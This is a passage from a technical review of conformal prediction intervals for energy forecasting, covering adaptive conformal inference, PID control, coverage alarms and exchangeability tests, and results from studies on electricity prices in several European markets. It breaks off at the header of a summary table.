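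Much of the gain probably comes from nights, when radiation is zero and a wide interval is unnecessary. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their fast adaptation can cause brief lapses in coverage when conditions change quickly. An operator who uses the intervals to set reserves should examine those lapses before judging the intervals by their average width.

### Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive conformal inference* (ACI) changes the target level instead of the errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value α_t that changes after every outcome:

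α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t).

Here miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside its interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size the forecaster chooses. The interval at time t uses the 1 − α_t quantile of the calibration errors, so a lower α_t gives a wider interval.

For 90% intervals, α is 0.1. A miss lowers α_t by 0.9γ and a hit raises it by 0.1γ, so nine hits undo one miss. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t from 0.100 to 0.091, and the next interval uses the 0.909 quantile. If more than one in ten intervals keep missing, α_t keeps falling and the intervals keep widening.

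ACI has a long-run guarantee that requires no assumption about the data. The proof first shows that α_t cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. When α_t is below 0, the interval is infinitely wide, so the outcome is a hit and α_t rises. When α_t is above 1, the interval is empty, so the outcome is a miss and α_t falls. Each step changes α_t by less than γ, so α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

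Now let M be the number of misses in T steps. Adding up all the updates gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ × (αT − M),

and rearranging gives

M/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the gap between the actual miss rate M/T and the target α is at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT).

With α_1 = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.91/10 (9.1 percentage points) for γ = 0.01 and 0.95/50 (1.9 percentage points) for γ = 0.05.

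For an operator who mainly fears misses, the relevant bound is smaller than these figures. The miss rate exceeds its target only if α_t has fallen, and α_t can fall by at most α_1 + γ. The excess is therefore at most 0.11/10, or 1.1 percentage points, for γ = 0.01 and 0.3 points for γ = 0.05. The larger figures limit how far the miss rate can fall below its target, which happens when intervals are too wide.

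Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of 12 stocks, using γ = 0.005. They showed four stocks on which a fixed α clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over rolling periods of 500 trading days stayed within the range that independent misses would produce by chance. Because each period lasts about two years, the test could not show whether coverage failed for a few weeks.

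### The price of a fast response

The bound shrinks as γ grows, but a large γ can make the intervals useless. With an extreme value such as γ = 10, a hit raises α_t by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. Starting from 0.1, a hit takes α_t to 1.1, so the next interval is empty and misses. This takes α_t to −7.9, and the next eight intervals are infinitely wide. If the starting interval misses instead, nine infinitely wide ones follow. Either way, exactly one interval in every ten misses, whatever the model or the data, and nine of the ten are empty or infinitely wide.

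The same thing happens more mildly at realistic values of γ. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take α_t from 0.10 to −0.035, and at least the next seven intervals are infinitely wide. With γ = 0.01, it takes twelve misses in a row to push α_t below zero. Empty intervals are much rarer, because α_t exceeds 1 only after a very long run of hits.

Large step sizes also widen the intervals when there is nothing to adapt to. Zaffran and colleagues calculated that for exchangeable, normally distributed errors, ACI widens 99% intervals by 1.6% on average with γ = 0.03 and by 3.4% with γ = 0.05. On the strongly correlated errors where a fixed α covered 72.6%, ACI covered 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. As the dependence grew stronger, the step size that gave the narrowest intervals first rose and then fell, so there is no simple rule for choosing it.

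*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee of such online methods as weaker than the usual one, because it applies only to the average over the whole stream of forecasts. A method can meet this guarantee and still fail at the same hour every day. In the earlier example, intervals miss far too often at the evening peak, but the overall miss rate is exactly 10%, so the rises and falls in α_t cancel out over the day and ACI does not correct the peak.

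Running ACI separately for each hour of the day solves this, but each version then gets only one outcome a day. With γ = 0.01, the guarantee still allows the miss rate for 18:00 to be up to 3 points above its target after a year.

ACI also does little to adapt interval width to conditions, because α_t applies the same quantile to easy and hard cases. On the Atlanta solar data, ACI's intervals had a mean width of 143.9, slightly wider than those from plain split conformal prediction. To get widths that vary by hour, the forecaster still needs to combine ACI with a normalised score or quantile regression.

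### Combining step sizes, and PID control

Zaffran and colleagues proposed AgACI (aggregated ACI) to avoid having to choose the step size γ. It runs ACI with many step sizes, 30 in their main comparison, and outputs a weighted average of the resulting bounds. The weights depend on each version's past pinball loss and are computed separately for the lower and upper bounds. The method replaces infinite bounds with a large fixed limit before averaging. Using whichever γ had worked best so far gave too little coverage. Zaffran and colleagues left open whether AgACI keeps ACI's long-run guarantee.

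The study compared the methods on simulated data with increasingly correlated noise, using 200 past values, 100 test values and 500 repetitions. AgACI covered at least 89.8% at every strength of dependence. Split conformal prediction with regular refitting maintained its coverage until the correlation parameters reached about 0.9. EnbPI's coverage fell as the dependence grew, although it did well with a different type of noise. In exchange for their coverage, ACI and AgACI produced infinite intervals more often, which is largely hidden because the study mainly measures width by the median.

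*Conformal PID control*, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani introduced in 2023, borrows its design from the controllers that regulate industrial machinery. It adjusts the half-width q directly, in megawatts or euros, as the sum of three terms:

- The proportional term rises by η × R × (1 − α) after a miss and falls by η × R × α after a hit, where η is a step size and R is the range of recent errors. With η = 0.1 and R = 400 MW, a miss in a 90% interval adds 36 MW and a hit removes 4 MW.
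- The integral term depends on the total excess of misses since the start and grows steeply as that excess builds up.
- The third term is a forecast of the next error's size, so the interval can widen before a predictable change such as the Monday morning rise in demand.

A user has to choose several settings for this controller. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PID-Expert, which runs 343 controllers with different settings and takes a weighted average of their half-widths. Controllers with narrow intervals and few misses gain weight. The penalty for a miss rises whenever the published interval misses and falls slightly when it does not.

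Liu and colleagues simulated series of 6,000 values whose mean stayed constant, drifted smoothly or jumped. The table shows results for 90% intervals, averaged over 100 trials. The last column gives the lowest coverage in any window of 500 forecasts.

| Mean of the series | Method | Coverage | Mean width | Lowest rolling coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | AgACI | 90.0% | 3.30 | 87.5% |
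| Constant | Single PID controller | 90.0% | 3.41 | 89.2% |
| Constant | PID-Expert | 90.0% | 3.34 | 88.6% |
| Smooth drift | AgACI | 90.3% | 5.69 | 87.0% |
| Smooth drift | Single PID controller | 89.9% | 5.08 | 88.8% |
| Smooth drift | PID-Expert | 89.7% | 4.98 | 87.3% |
| Jumps | AgACI | 90.1% | 4.44 | 84.8% |
| Jumps | Single PID controller | 90.0% | 4.26 | 88.8% |
| Jumps | PID-Expert | 89.9% | 4.17 | 87.3% |

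PID control clearly helped when the mean moved, while AgACI gave the narrowest intervals when nothing changed. PID-Expert's intervals were only about 2% narrower than a single controller's, and its worst periods were slightly worse. I would be cautious about applying these figures to operations, because the point forecast in the simulation was always zero, so the interval width alone had to absorb every change in the mean. The comparison also used a version of AgACI that averages the levels α_t, whereas the original averages the bounds.

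Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on a year of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, using four forecasting models. PID-Expert's intervals were 4.8% to 6.6% narrower than those of the single controller and covered 89.6% to 90.0% of outcomes.

### A break in the simulated data

Stocker and colleagues tested what happens when a series changes just after calibration. They used 300 values for training, 300 for calibration and 300 for testing. They raised the mean by one standard deviation of the noise, starting at the first test value, and never refitted the model. Over 50 repetitions, plain split conformal prediction covered about 84% of test values instead of 90%. Using only the last 50 calibration errors lowered coverage to 81%, because those errors also came from before the change.

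ACI and EnbPI kept coverage near 90%, as did two versions that gave more weight to recent calibration errors. The success of the weighted versions is hard to explain because, according to the test description, all their errors predate the break, and reweighting old errors cannot account for a later shift in the mean. The results for ACI and EnbPI are more convincing because both methods use outcomes from after the break.

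The results also depend on the choice of score. *Distribution-aware* scores set the width of each interval from the spread of the model's predicted distribution. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* reports that, on one solar power series, combining these scores with quantile regression lowered a modified Winkler score from 0.36 to 0.23 or 0.22. The modified score adds an extra penalty when coverage is too low.

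The advantage depends on whether the predicted spread grows when the errors do. In a simulated break with no recalibration, some scores based on *Monte Carlo dropout* reached acceptable coverage, but none based on quantile regression did. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a neural network's forecast with random parts of the network switched off, and these forecasts spread out more on the unfamiliar data. On pedestrian counts from the COVID-19 period, no combination of model and score fully restored coverage.

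### When outcomes arrive late

ACI's proof assumes that each outcome is known before the next interval is issued. Day-ahead forecasting violates this assumption because tomorrow's interval has already been issued by the time a miss occurs this evening.

Late outcomes can also make ACI overreact, so longer delays need a smaller step size γ. Suppose an operator issues hourly forecasts 24 hours ahead, with one α_t for all of them, and conditions suddenly change. The operator has already issued 24 intervals. If half of them miss, α_t falls by 0.48 with γ = 0.05, from 0.10 to −0.38. It then takes 76 hits to bring α_t back to zero, so the intervals would be infinitely wide for more than three days. With γ = 0.005, α_t falls only to 0.052.

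Wang and Girolimetto keep a separate record of errors for each forecast horizon and add an error only once its outcome is known. They report that nobody has established a long-run guarantee for this version of ACI beyond one step ahead. PID control has such a guarantee at each horizon if the errors are bounded and the integral term can grow strong enough. Its margin for a finite number of forecasts widens with the delay before outcomes are known. Long-run guarantees do not ensure coverage in any particular week, or for all hours of a day together.

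### Alarms on coverage

An operator can monitor rolling coverage over N forecasts and raise an alarm when it falls too low. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* defines a minimum acceptable coverage that could serve as the threshold:

1 − α − 1.645 × √[α(1 − α)/N].

For 90% intervals and 100 forecasts, the alarm threshold is 85.1% coverage, so 15 misses trigger it. That threshold suits a single test but not continuous monitoring. Even if the intervals are calibrated and misses are independent, about 7% of 100-forecast blocks will have at least 15 misses. For hourly forecasts checked in separate blocks, that means about six false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 20 misses reduces this to about one in six years. Within one block, the higher threshold still detects a fall in coverage to 75% about nine times in ten, but a fall to 84% only about one time in six. Real misses cluster,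 so false alarms will be more frequent than these figures suggest.

When the intervals adapt, a coverage alarm can miss that the forecasts have got worse. ACI can bring coverage back to 90% by making the intervals three times as wide, and the alarm will not go off even though the forecasts have become almost useless. The operator should therefore also monitor the interval width, α_t, and the coverage of a set of intervals that is never adjusted.

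### Testing for a break in exchangeability

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed a more formal alarm, the *conformal test martingale*, which works like a series of fair bets against the errors being exchangeable. The forecaster ranks each new error among all earlier ones. If the errors are exchangeable, the new one has a 10% chance of being in the largest tenth, regardless of how earlier errors ranked.

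Suppose the forecaster starts with a capital of 1, triples it when a new error is in the largest tenth, and multiplies it by 7/9 otherwise. If the errors are exchangeable, the bet is fair because the capital is multiplied on average by 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. The probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. If errors grow so that 30% of new ones fall in what used to be the largest tenth, the capital typically reaches 100 after about 30 forecasts.

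This test takes much longer to detect a break after a quiet period, because its capital shrinks. A hundred ordinary forecasts reduce the capital to about one hundred-thousandth of its starting value. The forecaster can reset it to 1 whenever it falls lower. The 1% lifetime limit then no longer holds, but if errors are independent, the average number of forecasts before a false alarm is still at least the threshold. With hourly data, a threshold of 8,760 therefore gives at most about one false alarm a year, and the test detects the break described above after about 60 forecasts.

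Forecast errors in energy and network operations are never fully exchangeable, so an ordinary cold spell will eventually trigger a false alarm in a sensitive test. Dividing each error by the typical error for its hour and season prevents some of these false alarms. Testing one value per day, such as the largest scaled error, prevents some more.

### What to do after an alarm

Before recalibrating, the operator should rule out a data fault. A failed meter, a missing weather feed or a clock change can produce the same misses as a real change in demand, and recalibrating on faulty data would make the intervals worse.

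If the change is real, the quickest response is to widen the intervals, for example by basing their width on the largest error of the past year until better information is available. Wider intervals cost money in unused reserve or capacity, so the operator should set a date or condition for narrowing them again.

Recalibrating on errors from after the break gives a better interval width but takes time. If each hour of the day is calibrated separately, it provides only one error a day, so collecting the 99 errors needed for a 99% interval takes more than three months. Pooling neighbouring hours shortens the wait, if their errors are similar in size.

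Widening the interval is a poor remedy when the forecast is biased. If demand now exceeds the forecast by 300 MW on average, adding 300 MW to the forecast restores coverage without widening the interval. Calibrating the two bounds separately has a similar effect, since the misses are above the interval and only the upper bound has to move. Retraining the model is the lasting solution once enough new data exist. The forecaster then has to compute new calibration errors, because the old ones came from the previous model.

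After an alarm, the operator can switch to a simple fallback forecast, such as demand at the same hour a week earlier, with its own conformal interval. If the fallback always runs alongside the main model, its recent coverage will already be known when the alarm comes. The operator can return to the main model once that model has had the better Winkler score for a period fixed in advance.

The system should hand the decision to a person when the fallback fails too, or when an interval becomes infinitely wide or empty. Software can replace an infinite bound with a physical limit, such as a link's capacity, or a market's price cap, but that number is no longer a forecast. That person needs to know when the misses began, whether the actual values fell above or below the intervals, and which inputs changed. They also need a reserve level or traffic limit that is safe to use until the cause is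 clear.

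## Tests on electricity prices and energy demand

Researchers have tested conformal intervals on electricity prices from the Nordic countries, Germany, France, Italy and Ireland. In calm periods, the intervals usually contained close to the nominal share of actual prices, but they contained too few when prices rose sharply in late 2021. Plain conformal intervals were also often wider than necessary.

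### An early test in three markets

Kath and Ziel released their preprint in 2019 and published the paper in 2021. They tested intervals on three hourly price series:

- the Nord Pool day-ahead price for the Nordic countries, tested on 182 days from July to December 2013
- the average price of all trades for each delivery hour in the German intraday market, tested on 831 days from June 2014 to September 2016
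- an unnamed market from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom), tested on 365 days to December 2013

Kath and Ziel built a separate model for each hour of the day and refitted it daily. The inputs included prices from one, two and seven days earlier, the previous day's highest and lowest prices, and the day of the week. The German models also used forecasts of demand and wind output, and the GEFCom models used demand forecasts. The German models did not use the day-ahead price, because Kath and Ziel wanted a similar set-up in all three markets. A trader who added it might get narrower intervals.

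The point forecasts came from three models. The lasso is a linear regression that drops weak inputs, nearest neighbours averages the outcomes of the most similar past days, and a support vector machine (SVM) is a regression that can fit curved relationships. Kath and Ziel put normalised conformal intervals around each forecast and compared them with quantile regression averaging (QRA), which combined all three. The table gives their results for 90% intervals. The last two columns show how many of the day's 24 hours passed each of Christoffersen's tests. The first test checks only the miss rate, and the second also checks whether misses follow one another.

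| Market | Method | Coverage | Mean width (per MWh) | Winkler score | Miss rate passed | Both passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | Conformal, lasso | 89.5% | €7.7 | 10.8 | 23 | 18 |
| Nord Pool | Conformal, neighbours | 90.0% | €7.7 | 11.2 | 19 | 16 |
| Nord Pool | Conformal, SVM | 90.3% | €6.7 | 9.4 | 23 | 18 |
| Nord Pool | QRA | 80.9% | €6.2 | 10.2 | 4 | 4 |
| German intraday | Conformal, lasso | 90.0% | €17.7 | 26.5 | 24 | 14 |
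| German intraday | Conformal, neighbours | 89.4% | €32.7 | 49.6 | 24 | 0 |
| German intraday | Conformal, SVM | 90.2% | €20.2 | 30.1 | 24 | 14 |
| German intraday | QRA | 83.3% | €17.5 | 31.5 | 13 | 8 |
| GEFCom | Conformal, lasso | 87.7% | $21.4 | 52.0 | 22 | 9 |
| GEFCom | Conformal, neighbours | 85.4% | $40.2 | 142.7 | 11 | 0 |
| GEFCom | Conformal, SVM | 86.2% | $24.5 | 67.5 | 15 | 0 |
| GEFCom | QRA | 87.4% | $30.4 | 48.6 | 19 | 3 |

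The conformal intervals covered close to 90% of prices in the first two markets but fell 2 to 5 points short on GEFCom. QRA fell 7 to 9 points short in the first two, probably because Kath and Ziel fitted its quantiles on only eight weeks of prices. That gives 56 observations for each hour of the day, of which about three should lie below the 0.05 quantile and three above the 0.95 quantile. The conformal intervals used about 82 calibration errors per hour and pooled errors above and below the forecast.

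On Nord Pool, QRA nevertheless had a better Winkler score than two of the three conformal versions. The score is the mean interval width plus 20 times the average distance by which outcomes fall outside the interval, so the typical size of a miss can be calculated from the table. QRA's penalty was 10.2 − 6.2 = 4.0, which is an average distance of €0.20 over all hours, or about €1.05 per miss. The same calculation gives about €1.48 per miss for the conformal lasso intervals. QRA missed almost twice as often as they did, but by less on average. An operator who pays for each unit of shortfall might reasonably prefer QRA here, but its coverage is too low for an operator who has promised 90%.

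On GEFCom, QRA had the best score, although the conformal lasso intervals were much narrower and had almost the same coverage. The lasso intervals scored worse because outcomes fell outside them by a larger margin, about $12 on average, compared with about $7 for QRA.

The intervals do worse on tests for clustering than on average coverage. In the German market, the conformal intervals around the nearest-neighbour forecast had an acceptable miss rate at every hour of the day, but the misses came in runs, and none of the 24 hours passed the combined test of miss rate and clustering. A model that averages similar past days may be slow to follow a change in the price level, and conformal calibration does not correct for this until the new errors enter the calibration set.

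Passing the miss-rate test is also weak evidence of calibration on Nord Pool, because the test covers only 182 days. An hour of the day can pass with 11 to 26 misses, which means coverage between 85.7% and 94.0%. With the 831 German days, the passing range narrows to between 88.0% and 91.9%.

Kath and Ziel also checked individual quantiles and found larger errors than the interval coverage suggested. Errors in the two bounds can offset each other in the coverage figures, so the figures in the table are not reliable for a reader who needs only the upper bound.

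### Which ingredient helped

Unlike plain error quantiles, normalised conformal intervals are symmetric around the forecast, use errors from data held out of training, and scale with the predicted size of the error. Kath and Ziel added these three features one at a time, in 144 separate computations. The table gives Winkler scores for their 90% intervals, with the SVM first and the lasso second.

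| Errors used | Nord Pool | German intraday | GEFCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training errors, separate quantile for each bound | 11.1 / 11.6 | 30.6 / 28.2 | 113.0 / 72.6 |
| Training errors, symmetric | 10.8 / 11.2 | 28.7 / 26.7 | 89.2 / 57.3 |
| Held-out errors, symmetric | 11.1 / 11.4 | 30.4 / 28.4 | 91.1 / 70.8 |
| Training errors, symmetric, normalised | 9.6 / 11.8 | 29.4 / 26.4 | 95.1 / 57.6 |
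| Held-out errors, symmetric, normalised | 9.4 / 11.2 | 30.1 / 26.5 | 67.5 / 52.0 |

Symmetry improved the score in all six cases. Using held-out errors without normalising them made it worse in all six, sometimes only slightly, probably because the forecasting model was then trained on only three quarters of the data. Normalising the held-out errors improved all six again, by about a quarter on GEFCom but by only 1% to 15% elsewhere. In the German market, the full method was no better than symmetric training errors, which take almost no computation.

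Intervals built from training errors were not always too narrow, although theory suggests they should be. On Nord Pool, symmetric intervals of this kind covered 93% to 96% of outcomes, perhaps because the test months were easier to forecast than the months before them. On GEFCom, where the SVM's training errors were a poor guide to its errors on new data, these intervals covered only 82%, compared with 86% for the conformal version.

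The benefit of symmetry may depend on the market. Kath and Ziel found their errors to be nearly symmetric, and in that case pooling both sides doubles the number of observations behind each bound. Many forecasters correct the two bounds separately because price errors are skewed, and this could easily work better in a market with frequent upward spikes and few downward ones.

They also tried replacing outliers in the price data before fitting. This made coverage, width and the Winkler score about 5% to 10% worse, so they left the outliers in. They advised energy companies to run the same step-by-step comparison on their own market before choosing a version. That seems right, given how much the results varied between markets.

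### French prices in a calm year

Zaffran and colleagues tested 90% intervals on French day-ahead prices for 2019. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, for each hour of the day. The inputs were the demand forecast, the day of the week, and all 24 hourly prices from both the day before delivery and seven days before. Each model used three years of data, the earlier half for training and the later half for calibration.

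The risk in this test was that intervals would be too wide. French prices had reached €800/MWh in autumn 2016, but 2019 had few peaks and an average price of about €40/MWh. Split conformal intervals calibrated once, on data that ended in 2018, covered well over 90% of prices. Daily updating removed old peaks from the calibration data, which reduced the excess coverage but did not eliminate it. EnbPI, which takes its errors from copies of the model trained on resampled data, also covered too much.

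Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which adjusts the target level after each outcome according to whether the interval contained it, gave the narrowest intervals with correct coverage at both step sizes tested (0.01 and 0.05). AgACI, which combines many step sizes, produced intervals that contained slightly more than 90% of outcomes. These were narrower than intervals with no adjustment but slightly wider than those from ACI with a well-chosen step size. The extra width may be acceptable because AgACI doesn't require choosing a step size.

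Day-ahead prices suit these methods unusually well. The auction for today's prices closed yesterday, so the forecaster knows all 24 hourly prices before issuing tomorrow's intervals, and ACI can update without delay.

The widths in this comparison are medians, so they don't reflect occasional infinite intervals. In the simulations by Zaffran and colleagues described earlier, ACI produced infinite intervals for at most 0.04% of forecasts with a step size of 0.01, but for 1.1% to 6.2% with a step size of 0.05. The intervals from the smaller step size missed the actual value in fewer than a quarter of those cases, so most of the infinite intervals were unnecessary.

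In the same simulations, choosing calibration days at random, as Kath and Ziel did, gave clearly narrower intervals and slightly lower coverage than calibrating on the latest days.

On one test day, January 25, 2019, actual prices were far from the point forecasts, but most methods' intervals still contained the price at almost every hour until 17:00. EnbPI's intervals began to miss the price at 11:00.

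### French prices in the 2021 crisis

Results from a calm year are weak evidence of how intervals behave in a crisis. In *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 2020 and 2021, which included the COVID-19 lockdowns and the start of the European gas crisis. They forecast prices for five hours of each day (3, 8, 13, 18 and 23) and reported results separately for the periods before and after September 1, 2021.

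The forecasts used more inputs than those in the earlier study, including gas, coal and oil prices, expected renewable output and the announced availability of French nuclear power stations. The relation between these inputs and the price changed during the test. By September 2021, the point forecasts depended much more on fuel prices and less on the forecast of demand not met by renewables. Errors from 2019 were therefore a poor guide to errors in late 2021.

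The tests started from five quantile regression models: a linear model, a lasso, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and an additive model, which sums a smooth curve for each input. Before September 2021, only the random forest and the additive model reached their nominal coverage. Afterwards, none did, even though their intervals had widened.

Dutot and colleagues tested a standard conformal correction on the linear model and the random forest, and coverage stayed below target in both periods. For the random forest after September, the correction made coverage worse. The cause is the chronological split. If the forecaster uses the latest half of the data for calibration, the model learns only from the older half. With a four-year window, its training data ends about two years before the day it forecasts.

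Their remedy was to match the age of the calibration errors to the forecast:

1. For each past day in the calibration set, train a model on a window that ends just before that day.
2. Forecast the day with that model and record how far the price fell outside the predicted range.
3. Train a model on the latest data for tomorrow's forecast, and correct its bounds with the recorded errors.

Every calibration error then comes from a one-day-ahead forecast, like the one the operator will use. This requires many models, but an operator who already retrains every day has most of what it needs, because it can use the errors from its past forecasts. The method has no coverage guarantee when the data are not exchangeable.

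With matched errors, both models reached their nominal coverage before September 2021 and had better interval widths. Afterwards, the linear model came much closer to nominal coverage, and the random forest regained the coverage it had lost under the standard correction. Adding AgACI improved coverage further in the last four months, but coverage remained below the nominal level.

Dutot and colleagues got the best results by combining many such intervals. They ran AgACI on all five models, with training windows from 90 days to four years, and weighted the resulting bounds by their recent pinball loss. After September 2021, the combined intervals had about the same coverage as a simple average of all the forecasts but were narrower.

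The lower bound's weights shifted at Easter 2020, when a public holiday during lockdown pushed prices far below zero. The upper bound's weights shifted in September 2020, when wind output in France fell below 1 gigawatt while nuclear output was unusually low. In October 2021 the models had almost equal weights for both bounds, because all of them were performing badly and spreading the weight reduced the risk.

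At nominal levels of 95% and 98%, the random forest received much of the weight for the lower bound and the additive model for the upper one. This is probably because an additive model can extend a trend beyond the highest price in its training data, which a random forest can't do because it averages prices it has already seen. The difference is a good reason to choose the method separately for each bound.

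The last period contains only 122 days. If each day counts as one independent case, the standard error of a 90% coverage figure is 2.7 percentage points, so small differences in coverage between methods in that period could be due to chance. Dutot and colleagues left price peaks for later work, and a 2026 test on British prices examines them.

### Reliability at each hour in Germany and Italy

Average coverage can look acceptable even when coverage is consistently wrong at certain hours. Neural networks had produced some of the sharpest price forecasts but failed coverage tests at various hours, a problem Brusaferri and colleagues tried to correct.

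Brusaferri and colleagues ran their tests on data from the German day-ahead market for June 27, 2019 to the end of 2020, and from six Italian price zones for August 31, 2018 to August 31, 2019. The inputs were recent prices, the day of the week, forecasts of demand and renewable output and, for Germany, the gas price. Each forecast averaged four networks, which were retrained every day. The full experiment required about 76,580 training runs.

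Some networks predicted quantiles directly. Others predicted the parameters of a normal distribution, a Student's t distribution, or a Johnson's SU distribution, which has adjustable skew and tails. Brusaferri and colleagues then corrected each bound at each hour, using the errors from the previous 182 days. In another version, they updated every correction daily by conformal PI control, which uses the first two terms of the PID controller.

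The table compares 80% intervals from the quantile networks with plain conformal intervals, which extend equally far above and below a point forecast. Each cell gives coverage and then the Winkler score.

| Zone | Quantile networks, uncorrected | Conformal correction | Correction with daily control | Plain conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 75%, 17.71 | 78%, 17.50 | 80%, 17.45 | 79%, 20.27 |
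| Northern Italy | 73%, 22.07 | 77%, 21.89 | 80%, 21.79 | 81%, 22.64 |
| Central-northern Italy | 75%, 23.87 | 77%, 23.70 | 78%, 23.57 | 79%, 24.30 |
| Central-southern Italy | 75%, 24.66 | 77%, 24.14 | 78%, 24.09 | 79%, 24.88 |
| Southern Italy | 74%, 26.00 | 76%, 25.45 | 78%, 25.26 | 78%, 27.48 |

In Sardinia and Sicily, the corrections with daily control raised coverage from 71% and 75% to 78%.

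The German results show that coverage alone is a poor basis for choosing a method. Plain conformal intervals covered 79% of prices, almost exactly the target, but their Winkler score was 16% worse than that of the corrected quantile networks. It was also worse than that of the uncorrected networks, which covered only 75%. The plain intervals scored badly because their width hardly varies with the day's conditions. In the four Italian zones in the table, the gap in Winkler score between the plain intervals and the corrected networks was 3% to 9%.

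The corrections improved the networks' scores by only 1% to 3%. Their main benefit was better coverage without a loss of sharpness. The best German score, 17.18, came from the Johnson's SU networks with daily control, which raised their coverage from 74% to 80%.

Corrections also made the choice of distribution less risky. Intervals from uncorrected normal distributions covered 85% of prices in central-northern Italy and 70% in Sicily, so they were too wide in the first zone and too narrow in the second. Daily control changed the coverage to 81% and 79%.

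Kupiec's test at each hour of the day also gave better results after the conformal corrections. QRA's average coverage was 76% to 79% across the seven markets, but coverage varied noticeably from hour to hour. Brusaferri and colleagues suggest that QRA's regression averages over the hours, so errors at different times of day offset one another. Average coverage was much closer to target here than in Kath and Ziel's test. QRA was fitted on 182 days of data instead of 56, but the target was also easier, because an 80% interval depends less on rare prices.

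These hourly tests can miss a small but steady shortfall in coverage. With one year of data, an 80% interval passes if its coverage is between roughly 76% and 84%. The quantile networks with daily control covered 78% in five of the six Italian zones. Each shortfall could be due to chance, and the five may not be independent because neighbouring zones often have similar prices, but the corrections may still be slightly too small. Brusaferri and colleagues used the same control settings in every market and expect finer tuning to help.

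The widest intervals in this study have 80% nominal coverage. The networks predicted only every tenth percentile because predicting every percentile for 24 hours would have required about 2,400 outputs. The results therefore do not directly support 95% or 99% bounds, which depend on much rarer prices. The test also ended before the price rises of 2021.

### Irish day-ahead and balancing prices

Balancing prices are a harder test than day-ahead prices. *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both the Irish day-ahead and balancing markets. Its forecasting models were a lasso regression on past prices, nearest neighbours, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees.

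O'Connor and colleagues built intervals around these forecasts using quantile regression, QRA, split conformal prediction, EnbPI and SPCI, which predicts the next error from the pattern of recent ones. The conformal methods designed for time series had better coverage than the traditional methods, but quantile regression gave narrower intervals. The researchers therefore combined the predictions of quantile regression, EnbPI and SPCI in an ensemble called Q-Ens, which they found kept high coverage with narrow intervals.

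The coverage guarantees of the individual methods do not carry over to Q-Ens, which combines their bounds. If one method's upper bound is too low and another's is right, their average will usually be too low. Q-Ens therefore needs its own coverage check in each market, preferably followed by a conformal correction of the combined bounds.

O'Connor and colleagues appear to be the first to use EnbPI and SPCI in the balancing market. They believed they were also the first to apply these methods to any electricity prices, but Zaffran and colleagues had applied EnbPI to French prices three years earlier. In O'Connor and colleagues' review of earlier work on the balancing market, simple models often beat complex machine-learning ones, so a forecaster should include a simple model in any comparison.

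### What intervals are worth to a trader

O'Connor and colleagues also simulated trading with a battery, buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. They tested single-trade and frequent-trade strategies in the two Irish markets. Q-Ens improved the returns in both markets.

Suppose a battery owner has a 90% prediction interval of €20 to €45 per megawatt-hour for tonight's electricity price and €75 to €130 for tomorrow evening's. The battery returns 85% of the energy it stores. If tonight's price stays below €45 and tomorrow evening's stays above €75, each megawatt-hour bought earns at least 0.85 × 75 − 45 = €18.75. If each of these two bounds has a 5% chance of being missed, the probability of earning at least that much is at least 90%. If the intervals really cover only 81% of outcomes, with misses split equally above and below, that minimum probability falls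 to 81%.

Higher returns in a simulation are weak evidence of good coverage. A battery's profit depends mainly on charging and discharging in the right hours. If a model forecasts every price €20 too high, its intervals may miss the actual prices all day, but the hours keep the same order from cheapest to most expensive, so the battery might follow nearly the same schedule. The owner needs a separate test to know whether the stated risk is correct, because a trading test only measures whether the forecasts are useful for that trade.

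Kath and Ziel describe a harder decision, for a power station that must run for at least three hours at a time. Its owner has sold the output in the day-ahead market. If intraday prices fall below the cost of production, the owner can buy the electricity back, shut the station down and save the fuel. The prices for the three hours may fall below that cost at different times, so an owner who waits until all three are low at once can miss opportunities. An owner who buys back one hour early risks the other two prices staying above the cost of production.

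A point forecast gives the most likely price for the remaining hours but not the risk of an incomplete purchase. Kath and Ziel suggest trading on the 50% interval and using wider intervals for later hours, whose prices have more time to change. They did not simulate the profits. The owner would also need to consider the three hours together, since separate hourly intervals don't give the probability that all three prices fall far enough.

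### Energy demand, wind and solar

All of these studies forecast prices. Several used demand forecasts as inputs, but none tested intervals for demand. Jeong's check of the Californian net load requirement, described earlier, is closer to the problem an operator faces.

Zaffran and colleagues discuss an experiment on hourly wind power and solar radiation by Xu and Xie, who developed EnbPI. EnbPI reached its target coverage, while split conformal intervals calibrated only once did not. Zaffran and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because only EnbPI kept receiving new outcomes. In their own simulations, refitting and recalibrating split conformal prediction improved it significantly, especially when errors were strongly correlated. EnbPI's advantage in Xu and Xie's experiment may therefore have come more from recent data than from the rest of its method.

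Some lessons from prices should also apply to demand. Calibrating each hour separately accounts for the daily pattern in both, and matching the age of calibration errors to the forecast makes sense for any series that drifts. Unlike prices, demand rarely jumps to many times its normal level, so a few extreme errors are less likely to determine the interval width.

The adaptive methods may do less well for demand, because each day's demand is known later than its day-ahead prices. The price studies also give little evidence about the upper bound alone, which matters most for upward reserve.

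### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table brings together the coverage results from the price tests.

| Study | Market and test period | Nominal coverage | Conformal intervals | Other intervals in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
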